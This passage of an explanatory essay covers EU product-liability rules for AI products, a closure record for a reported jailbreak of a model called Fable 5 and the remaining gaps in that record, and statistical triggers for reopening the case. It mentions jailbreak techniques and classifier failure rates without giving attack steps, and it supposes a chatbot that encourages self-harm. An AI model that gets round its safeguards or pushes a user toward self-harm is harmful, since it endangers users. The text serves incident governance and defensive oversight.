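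The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. It loses that defence if the defect results from a lack of updates that were needed for safety and within its control. This rule suits hosted models better than downloaded ones because the developer doesn't control updates to downloaded copies. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

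But the directive doesn't order anyone to issue updates, and it covers harms such as injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, not every bad answer. A court would ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves, and the developer knew of the tendency but had no complete fix. The developer could hardly argue that the defect was impossible to discover. It might argue that no model is free of such failures, while the injured person could point to a filter that competitors already used. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so courts will have to decide how much mitigation people can expect.

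### A closure record

By keeping a short record of the decision, a developer can close an incident without overstating what it has achieved. The table shows such a record for Fable 5, based on public information, and what a complete version would add.

| Entry | Public information about Fable 5 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of closure | Reported technique blocked | Any claim about the wider class |
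| Tests run | Anthropic tested the reported technique, and a government centre tested the old and new safeguards | Number of attempts, and how far the variants differed from the original |
| Remaining failure rate | Under 1% for the reported technique | The rate for unseen variants and informed attackers |
| Side effects | More harmless coding requests flagged | The rates before and after, and the quality of the replacement answers |
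| Versions still exposed | Mythos 5 shares the underlying model and has fewer safeguards by design | Confirmation that every cloud service offering Fable 5 has the new classifier |
| Reasons to reopen | The government can reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments | A technical finding that would restart the investigation |

Anthropic may well have the missing figures. It has good reason to keep some of them from attackers, but it could still share them with government testers. The record should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk, because someone may later have to defend the decision to close an incident at a low grade.

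Some reasons to reopen a case are events, such as the discovery of a universal jailbreak, evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or a new version of the main model or its classifier. Others are changes in a measured rate, and the developer should choose the threshold for these before seeing the results. Suppose the developer accepts a 1% failure rate and repeats a jailbreak test 300 times a week. The test will produce about three failures in an average week, and sometimes five or six by chance. If the developer reopens the case at eight or more failures, an unchanged system will cause a false alarm in only about 1% of weeks. If the true failure rate rises to 4%, the test will reach that threshold in about 90% of weeks.
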